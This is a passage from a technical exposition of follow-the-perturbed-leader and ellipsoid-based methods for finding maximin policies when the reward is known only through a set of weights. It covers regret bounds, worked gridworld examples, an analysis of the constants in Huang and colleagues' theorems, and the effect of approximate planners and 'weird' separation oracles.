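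*Dimension-Adaptive Accuracy Certificates for Convex Optimization* (Gladin, October 2026) describes the use of weighted cuts as an established principle. It adds a cutting-plane method for functions on a ball, in which the number of oracle calls depends on the number of independent directions among the cuts. If P_R were a ball around an estimated reward, the cuts would be the feature totals that the planner returns. With 25 features that always occur in five fixed combinations, the number of planner calls would depend on five dimensions instead of 25.

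None of these papers covers planning against a reward set known only through a separation oracle. The search over rewards therefore appears to be unpublished in this form, although its main components existed before 2018.

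## Approximating the maximin policy with follow-the-perturbed-leader

Follow-the-perturbed-leader (FPL) approximates a maximin policy without the outer ellipsoid search. The agent and the adversary play the planning game for many rounds. In each round, the agent adds up the adversary's past reward weights, adds random noise and runs the planner on the result. The adversary adds noise to the sum of the agent's past feature totals and picks the weights that give the result the lowest reward. A mixture of all the agent's policies then guarantees almost as much reward as a maximin policy. Huang and colleagues propose FPL as the practical alternative to their exact algorithm. FPL's error shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of rounds, but each round needs just one linear optimisation per player.

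### Why following the leader fails

Follow-the-perturbed-leader comes from online learning, where a decision maker must choose in every round before learning the loss. In *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, Kalai and Vempala (2005) study linear losses. In round t, the decision maker picks a vector d_t from a fixed set, then observes a vector s_t and incurs the loss d_t·s_t. For a commuter, d_t could mark the roads on the chosen route and s_t could list the day's travel time on every road. The commuter's regret is the total travel time minus that of the best single route in hindsight. The decision maker also has an optimiser M, which takes any vector s and returns the decision M(s) that minimises the loss. For the commuter, M is a shortest-path algorithm.

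An obvious rule is to follow the leader, which means choosing the decision that would have been cheapest so far, M(s₁ + … + s_{t−1}). Kalai and Vempala give a sequence with two options on which this rule does badly:

| Round | Totals before the round | Leader | Costs in this round | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | tie | (0, ½) | 0 or ½ |
| 2 | (0, ½) | option 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
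| 3 | (1, ½) | option 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | (1, 1½) | option 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 5 | (2, 1½) | option 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The leader is always the option that is about to incur a high loss. After 100 rounds the rule has a total loss of about 100, while either option alone would have had a loss of about 50. Every deterministic rule has this weakness, because an adversary can work out its next choice. With n options, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to the option the rule is about to choose and 0 to the others. Over T rounds, the rule's total loss is then T, while the best option's is at most T/n.

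### How noise limits the regret

FPL adds a random vector to the totals before it looks for the leader. In round t it draws p_t uniformly from the cube [0, 1/δ]^n and chooses M(s₁ + … + s_{t−1} + p_t). A smaller δ means more noise. Three constants describe the problem:

- D is the largest distance |d − d′|₁ between two decisions, where |x|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of x's entries.
- R is the largest possible cost |d·s| in one round.
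- A is the largest possible |s|₁.

Kalai and Vempala prove that FPL's expected total cost exceeds that of the best fixed decision by at most

δRAT + D/δ

Setting δ = √(D/(RAT)) makes the two terms equal and bounds the regret by 2√(DRAT). For two options whose losses alternate between (1,0) and (0,1), D = 2 and R = A = 1. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 283, while following the leader has a regret of about 5,000.

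The proof compares FPL with an imaginary leader that has foresight and already knows s_t when it chooses in round t.

1. **Foresight leaves no regret.** Suppose the foresighted leader has paid no more over the first T−1 rounds than the best decision for those rounds. Then it has also paid no more than M(s₁ + … + s_T) would have paid over them. In round T it chooses exactly this decision, so the inequality still holds after round T.
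2. **Noise costs at most D/δ.** Draw one noise vector p and treat it as the cost vector of an extra round 0. By step 1, the foresighted leader has no regret on this longer sequence. Leaving round 0 out again changes the comparison by at most (d − d′)·p for two decisions d and d′. This is at most D/δ, because no entry of p exceeds 1/δ.
3. **Losing the foresight costs at most δRA per round.** With foresight, the noisy total is uniformly distributed over a cube with side 1/δ. Without foresight, the cube is the same except for a shift by s_t. The two cubes share at least a fraction 1 − δA of their volume, and on the shared part the leader's choices are the same. On the rest, the costs differ by at most R.

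In the last step, R should be the largest difference in cost between two decisions in the same round. Reward weights can have either sign, so costs can be negative, and if R only bounded |d·s|, the costs of two decisions could differ by as much as 2R.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) uses the same two comparisons, but with noise from coin flips. With probability 1 − ε, the leader is ahead by more than a single round can change, so the algorithm makes the same choice whether or not it sees that round in advance.

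James Hannan published the idea of perturbing the totals in a 1957 paper on repeated games. Kalai and Vempala learned of his algorithm only after developing theirs. They simplified the analysis and extended the method to any linear problem with an efficient optimiser. Hannan let the noise grow with √t, which is useful when the number of rounds isn't known in advance. In *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* (2005), Hutter and Poland go further and adjust the noise to the losses so far.

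Hutter and Poland also prove that the bounds hold when the opponent reacts to earlier decisions, as in a game, provided that FPL draws fresh noise each round. Against a fixed sequence of costs, drawing the noise once works as well on average, but a reactive opponent could gradually infer a single noise vector from the decisions and exploit it. With fresh noise, the probabilities of the next decision depend only on the past cost vectors, so the bound applies to whatever sequence the opponent produces. The opponent may know all past decisions, but it must choose s_t without seeing the decision in round t.

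Kalai and Vempala's "lazy" version of follow-the-perturbed-leader can't be used here, because its guarantee covers only opponents that don't react, and the adversary in the planning game does. The lazy version would have saved computation by reusing its noise so that the noisy total rarely changes, calling the optimiser in a round only with probability δA.

### Why FPL suits planning better than multiplicative weights

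Multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, is the standard low-regret algorithm. It keeps a weight for every pure strategy, multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how well that strategy did, and chooses strategies in proportion to their weights. An agent with 100 states and 4 actions would have to update about 10^60 weights per round, so Huang and colleagues reject the method. FPL stores only the sum of the past reward weights, which is k numbers, and uses the planner to search through the policies.

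An optimiser isn't always enough to achieve low regret efficiently. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of optimiser for games with N actions. The first returns the best response to the opponent's past play. With only this kind, no efficient algorithm can in general achieve regret below order √N, according to Hazan and Koren. The second also accepts noise on the actions' scores, which lets FPL achieve an expected regret of order √(T ln N). *From Non-Convex to Strongly Convex* (2026) cites the same lower bound for general decision sets.

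A planner belongs to the more powerful kind because it accepts any reward weights. Adding noise to the k weights changes the scores of all policies at once and gives another reward function. By contrast, Dai, Luo and Chen (2022), in *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback*, describe an earlier FPL algorithm for MDPs that is inefficient even with a planner because it adds independent noise to every policy.

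Multiplicative weights can be practical when the strategies have enough structure. Kalai and Vempala mention an algorithm for shortest paths that computes the weights of all paths implicitly. *Efficient Kernelized Learning in Polyhedral Games Beyond Full-Information* (2025) develops related methods for games such as congestion games and Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields. These methods are efficient if certain sums over the strategies, called kernels, are easy to compute. Each type of game requires a new derivation, while FPL can use an existing planner unchanged.

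### From low regret to a maximin policy

The proof of the minimax theorem in the introductory section let the agent use a low-regret algorithm and the adversary answer each choice perfectly. In FPL both players use a low-regret algorithm. Let μ₁, …, μ_T be the agent's feature totals and w₁, …, w_T the adversary's weights, with averages μ̄ and w̄. Suppose the agent's regret is at most B₁ and the adversary's at most B₂:

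Σ_t μ_t·w_t ≥ max over μ of Σ_t μ·w_t − B₁

Σ_t μ_t·w_t ≤ min over w of Σ_t μ_t·w + B₂

Dividing by T turns the sums over one player's choices into averages, because the payoff is linear. Combining the two inequalities gives

min over w of μ̄·w ≥ max over μ of μ·w̄ − (B₁ + B₂)/T

The left side is the guarantee of the averaged policy. The maximum on the right is at least the maximin value, because w̄ lies in P_R and a maximin policy achieves at least that value under every member of P_R. The averaged policy therefore falls short of the maximin value by at most (B₁ + B₂)/T. If both regrets grow like √T, this bound shrinks like 1/√T.

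The agent can also use this inequality to check its result. One minimisation over P_R gives the guarantee of μ̄, and one planner call on w̄ gives an upper limit on what any policy can guarantee. The maximin value lies between these two numbers, so the agent can stop as soon as they are close enough, regardless of the theoretical bounds. Huang and colleagues' algorithm runs for a fixed number of rounds without this test.

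The adversary uses a low-regret algorithm instead of choosing the worst weights for μ_t because FPL picks a single deterministic policy in each round, and its regret bound no longer applies if the adversary sees that policy before choosing the weights. In the two-route example, the agent's regret would then grow by at least 10 per round, as it did for the robot that could choose only pure routes.

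Removing the noise from both players gives fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies converge to a solution in zero-sum games. The alternating costs in the table above don't contradict this, because they were designed to defeat follow-the-leader, while in fictitious play the opponent also follows the leader. However, convergence can be very slow. Robinson's argument gives an error bound of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds when the players have m and n pure strategies, which is useless for 10^60 policies.

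In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error is always of order t^(−1/2). Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample in 2014, but it relied on an adversary to break ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with ten actions per player in which the error shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first step. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then constructed, for every whole number j ≥ 2, a game with (j+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the error shrinks like t^(−1/j), so the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. For j = 10, each player has 116 actions, and reducing the error tenfold takes ten billion times as many rounds.

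*Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that fictitious play is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm with step size 1/(t+1), and that a continuous-time version has an error of order 1/T. The discrete steps therefore make fictitious play slow. FPL also takes discrete steps, but its noise ensures an error of order 1/√T in every game of this kind, apart from constants that depend on the game.

### Algorithm 3, line by line

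Huang and colleagues' Algorithm 3 takes the number of rounds T as its input and works as follows:

1. Set δ = 1/(k√T). Each entry of the noise then lies between 0 and k√T.
2. Pick any policy π₁ and any reward weights w₁ to start with. In the printed version the loop also starts at round 1 and overwrites them, so they have no effect.
3. In each round t, draw p_t from [0, k√T]^k and run the planner on the reward weights w₁ + … + w_{t−1} + p_t. Record the policy π_t and its feature totals μ_t.
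4. In the same round, draw q_t from the same cube and find the weights w_t in P_R that minimise w·(μ₁ + … + μ_{t−1} + q_t). This is a linear minimisation over P_R, which the ellipsoid method can carry out with the separation oracle.
5. After T rounds, return the policy that picks one of π₁, …, π_T with equal probability and follows it to the end.

Neither player uses the other's current choice, so the agent could run steps 3 and 4 in parallel. The planner must handle rewards outside P_R, because the noise can push the sum in any direction with positive entries. The output may be a mixture of up to T policies, but the small linear program from the exact algorithm can find a mixture of at most k+1 of them with the same average feature totals.

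In the two-route example with T = 100, the noise lies between 0 and 20 because k = 2. Route A has feature totals (100,60) and route B has (70,90), so the planner picks A when the first of its two weights is larger and B when the second is. The adversary picks reward 1 when the first noisy feature total is smaller and reward 2 otherwise. The table shows six rounds with one possible set of noise draws.

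| Round | Past weights + p_t | Route | Past feature totals + q_t | Reward | Guarantee of the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) + (12,5) | A | (0,0) + (3,9) | 1 | 60 |
| 2 | (1,0) + (4,15) | B | (100,60) + (8,14) | 2 | 75 |
| 3 | (1,1) + (9,7) | A | (170,150) + (2,19) | 2 | 70 |
| 4 | (1,2) + (6,11) | B | (270,210) + (17,5) | 2 | 75 |
| 5 | (1,3) + (3,10) | B | (340,300) + (10,16) | 2 | 78 |
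| 6 | (1,4) + (1,8) | B | (410,390) + (3,18) | 2 | 80 |

After six rounds, the agent has taken A twice and B four times, which is exactly the maximin mixture, but the check described above can't yet confirm this. Route B earns 86.7 under the average reward weights of (1/6, 5/6), so the check shows only that the maximin value lies between 80 and 86.7.

The noise keeps the agent near the right mixture. The past weights are now (1,5), so the agent takes route A in round 7 only if the first entry of the noise exceeds the second by more than 4. This has probability 16²/800 = 0.32, close to the 1/3 that the maximin mixture requires. If the agent takes B too often, its first feature total falls behind. The adversary then switches to reward 1, which makes A more likely again.

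The same amount of noise has little effect on the adversary. One round changes the feature totals by up to 100, while the noise is never more than 20. The cubes in step 3 of the proof therefore don't overlap from one round to the next, and the regret bound gives no useful guarantee for the adversary. The adversary still does well in this small game, but Algorithm 3 was designed for feature totals of at most 1.

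### The guarantee in Theorem 2

Theorem 2 of Huang and colleagues states that for any ξ between 0 and 1/2, with probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the policy from Algorithm 3 earns at least

maximin value − k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ))/√T

under every reward in P_R. The probability refers to the noise draws.

The proof applies a high-probability version of the FPL bound to each player. With probability at least 1 − ξ, a player's regret is at most

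δC₁C₂T + 2C₃/δ + 2C₂√(T ln(1/ξ))

Here C₁ bounds |s|₁, C₂ bounds |d·s| and C₃ bounds |d|₁. The first two terms match δRAT + D/δ with D = 2C₃, since two decisions of size at most C₃ are at most 2C₃ apart. The third term accounts for random variation and comes from the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random terms is likely to stray from the sum of their expected values, each taken given the earlier rounds.

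Huang and colleagues set C₁ = k, C₂ = k² and C₃ = k for both players. With δ = 1/(k√T), the three terms become k²√T, 2k²√T and 2k²√(T ln(1/ξ)), so each player's regret is at most

B = k²√T(3 + 2√ln(1/ξ))

Both bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − 2ξ. By the regret argument above, the shortfall is then at most 2B/T, which is the expression in the theorem.

Two of the constants don't fit the paper's own definitions. A single feature total can reach 1/(1−γ), so the sum of the k totals can reach k/(1−γ), not k. This affects C₃ for the agent, whose decisions are feature totals, and C₁ for the adversary, which observes them. The theorem's proof is valid if one multiplies all feature totals by 1 − γ, which keeps them between 0 and 1 and doesn't change which policy is best. This also scales the shortfall by 1 − γ, so one has to multiply it by 1/(1−γ) to convert it back to ordinary discounted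 return.

The other constant is too large. With normalised totals between 0 and 1 and weights between −1 and 1, each of the k products in w·μ is at most 1 in absolute value, so |w·μ| is at most k, not k². The theorem still holds with k², but its bound is much weaker than necessary.

In one of their gridworld tests, with 25 features, Huang and colleagues report that the algorithm appears to converge after 325 iterations. For k = 25, T = 325 and ξ = 0.05, the theorem's shortfall is

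625 × (6 + 4 × 1.731)/18.03 ≈ 448

Normalised returns lie between −25 and 25, so every policy is within 50 of the maximin value. The theorem's bound is therefore uninformative for this run. The bound would fall below 50 only after more than 26,000 rounds and would reach 1 after about 65 million. In units of discounted return with γ = 0.95, the shortfall it allows in this run is about 8,960.

Better constants help, but not enough. For normalised totals, the agent has D = k, A = k and a largest difference of k between two policies in one round. The adversary's weights can be negative, so it has D = 2k, A = k and a largest difference of 2k. With δ = 1/√(kT), the expected regrets are at most 2k^1.5·√T and 4k^1.5·√T. Adding the Hoeffding–Azuma terms gives a shortfall of at most

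6k^1.5/√T + 3k√(ln(1/ξ)/(2T))

which is about 47 for the same numbers. That is a tenth of the original bound, yet it still covers almost the whole range of possible returns.

The bound is tighter still if every state has exactly one terrain type, because the normalised feature totals then add up to 1 and returns lie between −1 and 1. If each player gets its own noise level, the same calculation bounds the shortfall by 8√(k/T) plus a small term for luck. After 325 rounds this comes to about 2.5, which is uninformative because the returns of any two policies differ by at most 2. Reducing the main term to 0.1 would take 160,000 rounds.

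The prescribed noise is also very large for such a short run. For k = 25 and T = 325, each entry of p_t can be as high as 451, while the adversary's past weights add up to at most 324 in any coordinate, so the planner would mostly be responding to noise. In general, the noise can exceed the sum of the past weights whenever T is below k², here 625. Huang and colleagues don't report what noise level they used in their experiments. In other gridworld runs, they also average only the policies from the last 2,500 of 5,000 iterations. This discards the noisy early rounds, but the proof covers only the average over all rounds. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't explain the quick convergence they observed. Computing the guarantee of μ̄ and the planner's best return under w̄ would show how close such a run came to the optimum.

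Theorem 2 also counts the work per round. The agent's step takes one planner call. The adversary's step takes a number of oracle queries of order

k²((log k)² + ((b + f)(|S||A| + k) + log T)²)

where b and f are again the numbers of bits per transition probability and per state's features. If an expert's behaviour defines P_R, each of these queries runs the planner in the expert's environment, so finding the worst weights takes far more planner calls than finding the best policy. Huang and colleagues extend the theorem to planners that are only approximately optimal, at the cost of a small additional shortfall.

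### Faster rates

Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023) face a similar choice between methods in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*. Their forecasting algorithm solves a minimax problem with exponentially many strategies in every round. Where the problem has enough structure, they use the ellipsoid method, whose running time is polynomial in log(1/ε) for accuracy ε. Otherwise they use FPL, whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε.

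One way to speed up FPL is to let each player predict the other's next move. *Follow the Perturbed Leader* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2020) adds a guess g_t of the next cost vector to the past totals, and the regret depends on how wrong the guesses are. In a game where both players change their choices slowly, even a simple guess based on recent play can be accurate. A single noisy choice can jump from one policy to another, so the method draws many noise vectors per round, calls the optimiser on each and plays the average. The paper also proves that averaging over all possible noise is equivalent to adding a convex penalty to the objective, which keeps successive choices close together.

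Their method reaches an error of order 1/√T with T optimiser calls per player. Plain FPL has the same rate, but their method groups the calls into √T rounds of √T parallel calls. An agent limited to 10,000 planner calls could make them in 100 batches of 100, which saves a lot of time if it has 100 processors. The method applies to the planning game because the payoff is linear in each player's choice and both players have a linear optimiser.

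Players who can handle their full list of strategies need far fewer rounds. "Optimistic" Hedge combines multiplicative weights with such predictions, and its error is of order log(mn)/T for m and n strategies. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) proves that no deterministic learning method can beat order log(min{m,n})/T, so optimistic Hedge is optimal up to a constant factor when m = n. The logarithm keeps the number of rounds manageable even in enormous games, since the natural logarithm of 4^100 is about 139. However, an agent cannot use the method in a game of that size because it would have to update all 4^100 weights in each round.

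Other methods use linear optimisers without FPL's noise. *Projection-Free Algorithms for Minimax Problems* (2026) observes that such methods have lagged behind those for ordinary minimisation. Giang-Tran and Shafiee (2026), in *Projection-Free Algorithms for Nonsmooth Stochastic Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, give an algorithm that needs order 1/ε² iterations for accuracy ε, which again corresponds to an error of 1/√T. Its guarantee holds at every iteration, so the agent needn't fix T in advance. It can also replace the linear optimiser on one side with a projection, which finds the nearest point of the set and could suit a simple P_R such as a box or a ball. They prove that no algorithm can do better on their class of problems, but that class includes payoffs with kinks and noisy slopes. The planning game's payoff has neither, so their lower bound doesn't rule out a faster method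 that uses only a planner.

### When the rewards really do change

Algorithm 3 simulates the changing rewards, but FPL also works when an agent acts in an environment whose rewards change from one episode to the next. Even-Dar and colleagues started this line of research in 2009. Most later algorithms use mirror descent, which requires solving a convex optimisation problem over all state-action frequencies, whereas FPL only requires planning.

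Wang and Dong showed in 2020 that FPL's regret is near-optimal if the agent sees the whole reward function after each episode, although researchers had long believed that the method's simplicity led to higher regret. Dai and colleagues extend this result to agents that see only the losses of the actions they take. Over K episodes of H steps, with S states, A actions and known transitions, FPL's regret is of order H^1.5·√(SAK), leaving out logarithmic factors. This is √H times the regret of mirror descent, or ten times as much for episodes of 100 steps. With unknown transitions, the two methods have the same bound, H²S√(AK).

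When information about losses arrives late, the analysis of FPL needs few changes, while mirror descent needs more elaborate estimates of the losses. Dai and colleagues also use FPL to build the first low-regret algorithm for tasks that never restart, with random transitions and this limited feedback. The algorithm requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, and its regret grows like T^(5/6) over T steps.

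An agent may learn even less, such as only its total return for each episode. If rewards are linear in k features, this is a linear bandit problem, in which the decision maker observes only the cost d_t·s_t and not the vector s_t. The best earlier FPL algorithm for general decision sets had regret of order T^(2/3). *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits* (Wei, 2026) lowers this to order k^(5/4)·√T, up to logarithmic factors, using only a linear optimiser. Its main change is that the noise adapts to the algorithm's past estimates of the costs, for example through a normal distribution whose shape depends on them.

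## What survives when the planner is only approximate

Planners for large or continuous environments usually return suboptimal policies. FPL still works with such planners if their error is small enough. When the agent chooses its own policies, planning errors add to its regret. They are a bigger problem in the expert oracle, which may then accept reward weights outside P_R, and the accepted weights may not form a convex set.

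### Additive and multiplicative errors

A planner has additive error η if its policy always earns at least the optimal return minus η. With a multiplicative guarantee, the policy earns at least a given fraction of the optimal return, such as 99 percent. This guarantee makes sense only if the optimal return isn't negative.

Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues (2014), in *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning*, prove that FPL with additive error η has an expected regret of at most

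2√(DRAT) + 2ηT

The first term is the bound for an exact optimiser. The second comes from repeating Kalai and Vempala's three-step proof with an inexact optimiser. In the first step, the foresighted leader no longer has zero regret, because its current choice may be up to η worse than its next one on the totals so far. Each round of the induction therefore adds η to the bound. The second step, which treats the noise as an extra round, adds another 2η. The third step doesn't change, because equal noisy totals still lead to equal choices. In total, the planner's errors add (T+2)η, which the theorem rounds up to 2ηT.

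Here η is the planner's error on the accumulated weights, which grow with every round. In the gridworld run with 25 features and 325 rounds, an accumulated weight can reach 775, including the noise. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the weights by 2T before calling the planner and ask for an error of at most c/(2T), where the designer chooses c. The error on the undivided weights is then at most c. Their Theorem 5 states that this lowers the guarantee in Theorem 2 by at most 2c, as long as the oracle for P_R is still exact.

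Multiplicative errors can compound. Suppose an optimiser finds decisions whose loss is at most β times the minimum. The foresighted leader's current choice may then have β times the loss of its next choice on the totals so far, so the induction gains a factor of β in every round. Kalai and Vempala's best general bound is a factor of about β^T over T rounds. With an error of 1 percent per call, this bound reaches a factor of 25 after 325 rounds.

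If the optimiser's accuracy is adjustable, setting β close enough to 1 prevents this. To keep the total cost within about 10 percent of the minimum, Kalai and Vempala's rule sets β = 1 + 0.1/(6T), or 1.00005 for 325 rounds. They also identify an exception. If each entry of the approximate decision is, on average, at most β times the same entry of the exact one, the total cost rises only by a factor of β. Some algorithms for dividing graphs have this property, but planners generally don't, because two policies with almost the same return can collect very different features, as routes A and B do when the reward weights are nearly equal.

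*The Hidden Cost of Approximation in Online Mirror Descent* (2025) analyses additive errors in follow-the-regularised-leader, which adds a convex penalty to the past totals instead of noise. An error of η in each update adds a term of order √η·T to the regret. Keeping that term at order √T requires errors of order 1/T, whereas errors of order 1/√T are small enough for FPL. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) describes a version of FPL by Suggala and Netrapalli that also allows non-convex losses and an optimiser whose error grows with the noise.

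### Robust optimisation with an ordinary solver

Ben-Tal and colleagues developed approximate FPL for robust optimisation, where a solution x must satisfy constraints f_i(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u in an uncertainty set. They wanted to solve such problems using only a solver for the ordinary problem, in which u is fixed. Both their algorithms repeatedly update u, call the solver and average its answers.

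The first algorithm takes a gradient step in u towards larger constraint violations, then projects u back onto the uncertainty set. It requires a convex uncertainty set and constraints that are concave in u. If the set has diameter D and the gradients have length at most G, on the order of G²D²/α² solver calls give a solution that violates each constraint by at most 2α. This bound doesn't depend directly on the number of variables in x. The method also works for semidefinite programs, whose robust versions are NP-hard in general.

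The second algorithm updates u with FPL. This allows non-convex uncertainty sets if the constraints are linear in u and an algorithm can find an approximately worst u. Ben-Tal and colleagues apply it to quadratic programs by rewriting the constraints as linear in a longer vector.

However, Pokutta and Xu found in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) that the second algorithm can fail because the solver sees FPL's random choice before it answers. In their counterexample, u lies in the triangle with corners (1,1), (−1,−1) and (2,1), and x lies in the triangle with corners (0,1), (−2,−1) and (0,0). The goal is to choose x so that the lowest value of x·u is as high as possible, and x = (0,0) guarantees 0. FPL always picks a corner for u, and the solver answers with (0,1) or (−2,−1), which scores at least 1 against that corner. But every average of these two answers scores −1/5 or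 lower against some corner, so the algorithm's worst-case score never approaches 0.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem because neither player sees the other's current choice.

Pokutta and Xu also show that one player can safely respond to the other's current choice, provided the other uses a method such as online gradient descent, which involves no randomness and keeps regret low even against an opponent that sees that choice. In planning, the adversary would update w_t by gradient descent and the agent would run its planner on w_t alone. Multiplicative errors then don't compound. If the planner always achieves 90 percent of the optimal return, the average policy guarantees at least 90 percent of a non-negative maximin value, minus the adversary's average regret. However, gradient descent must find the nearest point of P_R after each step, while FPL needs only a linear minimisation.

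### An expert oracle that accepts too much

Huang and colleagues' Algorithm 4 is the expert oracle from Algorithm 1 with an approximate planner, so it returns "no" only if that planner's policy beats the expert by more than ε.

In the earlier example, the expert drives route A with tolerance 25, and the rewards are w = (q, 1−q). For q below 1/2, route B beats A by 30 − 60q, so P_R consists of all q ≥ 1/12, or about 0.083. Suppose the planner has an error of up to 3 and sometimes returns a policy that takes B with probability 0.9 and A otherwise.

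| q | Advantage of route B over the expert | Planner's policy | Its advantage over the expert | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 27.6 | B with probability 0.9 | 24.84 | "yes" |
| 0.05 | 27 | always B | 27 | "no" |
| 0.06 | 26.4 | B with probability 0.9 | 23.76 | "yes" |

An exact oracle would reject all three points. The inexact one accepts 0.04 and 0.06 but rejects their midpoint, 0.05, so the set it accepts isn't convex. Huang and colleagues describe this pattern in general terms, where the oracle accepts two weight vectors but rejects their midpoint.

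They call Algorithm 4 a "weird separation oracle", a term from Cai and colleagues, who faced this problem in auctions where finding the best allocation is too hard to do exactly. The accepted set may even consist of separate pieces. Two facts still limit what such an oracle can get wrong:

- Every "no" is correct, and its inequality holds throughout P_R. The inequality compares the expert with a policy that really exists, so it is one of those that define P_R.
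- A "yes" means that the expert is within ε + η of optimal. In the example, the oracle can accept only points with 30 − 60q ≤ 28, which means q ≥ 1/30.

The errors can therefore give the adversary extra rewards to choose from, but they never exclude a reward that belongs to P_R.

### Why the ellipsoid method still works

In each round of FPL, the adversary needs weights in P_R that minimise w·m, where m is the sum of the agent's past feature totals plus noise. Lemma 6 of Huang and colleagues shows that the ellipsoid method can find these weights with the weird oracle, apart from a small correction afterwards.

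Let P be the set of weights that satisfy every inequality the inexact planner could produce. P is convex and contains P_R. To test whether the adversary can reach a value v, the search looks for weights with w·m ≤ v. At each centre it checks this inequality first and then queries the weird oracle. It runs for as many steps as it would need with a true oracle for P.

If the oracle accepts a centre, the search has found weights with a value of at most v. If it accepts none, every cut was valid for P, so the final ellipsoid still contains all points of P with w·m ≤ v. That ellipsoid is too small to contain such a region, so there are no such points. A binary search over v therefore ends with weights that are at least as good for the adversary as any in P, and hence any in P_R. The proof uses only the cuts, not the shape of the accepted set.

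The result may lie outside P_R. An agent that always takes route A earns 63.3 under the worst reward in P_R, but the weird oracle may let the adversary choose q = 0.04, which gives 61.6.

Lemma 7 corrects this by multiplying the weights by ε/(ε+η). This also multiplies the expert's shortfall, which was at most ε + η and is now at most ε. In the example, (0.04, 0.96) becomes about (0.036, 0.857), and route B's advantage falls from 27.6 to 24.6. The correction changes the adversary's value by a fraction η/(ε+η). Huang and colleagues bound the size of w·m by 2k²T, so this costs the adversary at most c if

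η = cε/(2k²T − c)

Cai and colleagues' original result covers multiplicative errors, and it implies a guarantee for the exact nested algorithm, though Huang and colleagues don't mention this guarantee. Suppose the planner always achieves 90 percent of the optimal return, some policy collects no features, and P_R has an exact oracle. A weird oracle for P_F built from this planner never rejects a point in the copy of P_F scaled down to 90 percent. Whenever it accepts a point, some mixture of the policies the planner has already returned attains that point. If the maximin value is positive, the nested search therefore finds a policy that guarantees at least 90 percent of it, up to numerical precision. For FPL with the same planner, Kalai and Vempala's argument gives no useful bound.

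### How accurate the planner must be

Huang and colleagues' Algorithm 5 uses approximate FPL for the agent, and the weird oracle with the correction for the adversary. By Theorem 6, its guarantee is at most 4c lower than the one in Theorem 2 and holds with the same probability. Each player's errors account for 2c of the 4c.

For the gridworld run, k = 25, T = 325 and ε = 0.5. With c = 0.1, planning errors lower the guarantee by at most 0.4. (The limit of 2k²T holds here even for ordinary discounted returns if all weights lie between −1 and 1, because 1/(1−γ) = 20 is less than k.) The agent's planner needs an error of at most c/(2T), about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, on the divided weights. The planner in the expert oracle needs

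η = 0.1 × 0.5/406,250 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷

This precision is far finer than the shortfall in Theorem 2, which was 448 for the same run even in normalised units. Value iteration can still reach it without serious difficulty. Suppose every state has one terrain type, so optimal values lie between −20 and 20. After n sweeps from a starting guess of zero, the policy that looks best is within 760 × 0.95^n of optimal. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 220 sweeps, and reducing it to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ takes about 440. Pokutta and Xu likewise give a running time of order (|S|² + |S||A|)·log(1/η) for solving an MDP to accuracy η. Theorem 6 also allows planners whose running time grows in proportion to 1/η, but such a planner would take about 80,000 times as long to reach the smaller error as to reach 0.01.

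The requirement becomes stricter in longer runs. The shortfall in Theorem 2 falls to 1 after 65 million rounds, and η would then have to be about 6 × 10⁻¹³, which is near the limit of double-precision arithmetic.

An agent can often avoid the weird oracle. In the gridworld, the expert's map has only 100 cells, so policy iteration can solve it exactly. The original expert oracle then works, and Theorem 5 applies even if the agent's own 2,500-cell map is too large to solve exactly.

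The search over rewards from the exact algorithm is also less sensitive to planning errors, because it runs the planner on single reward vectors instead of accumulated totals. Let B be the lowest return that the planner finds at an accepted point. The earlier volume argument still shows that the recorded policies have a mixture that guarantees at least B − α. The optimal return at the point where the planner found B is at most B + η. Shrinking that point into P_R raises this limit by at most |B|η/ε. The mixture is therefore within

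α + η(1 + |B|/ε)

of the maximin value. With |B| at most 20 and ε = 0.5, a planning error of 0.001 costs at most 0.041. The extreme precision in Theorem 6 thus comes from FPL and its proof, and the maximin problem itself doesn't require it.

### When shrinking the weights fails

The correction requires ε > 0. If the designer assumes a perfectly optimal expert (ε = 0), the multiplier ε/(ε+η) is zero and scales every weight vector to zero. The designer can instead set ε to a small positive number, which keeps the true weights in P_R but enlarges the set. With ε = 0.01, the gridworld calculation gives η ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

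Shrinking the weights also takes them out of P_R if the designer has fixed the scale of the rewards. Huang and colleagues don't discuss this case, but one can repair the argument by moving the weights towards a point other than zero.

Let g(w) be the expert's shortfall, the optimal return under w minus the expert's return. This function is convex. Suppose the designer knows a weight vector w₀ in P_R with g(w₀) ≤ ε − τ for some τ > 0. If the weird oracle accepts w′, then g(w′) ≤ ε + η, and convexity gives

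g((τw′ + ηw₀)/(τ+η)) ≤ (τ(ε+η) + η(ε−τ))/(τ+η) = ε

The weighted average therefore satisfies the expert's constraint. It also satisfies any convex condition on the scale that both w′ and w₀ satisfy. Lemma 7 is the special case w₀ = 0, for which τ = ε.

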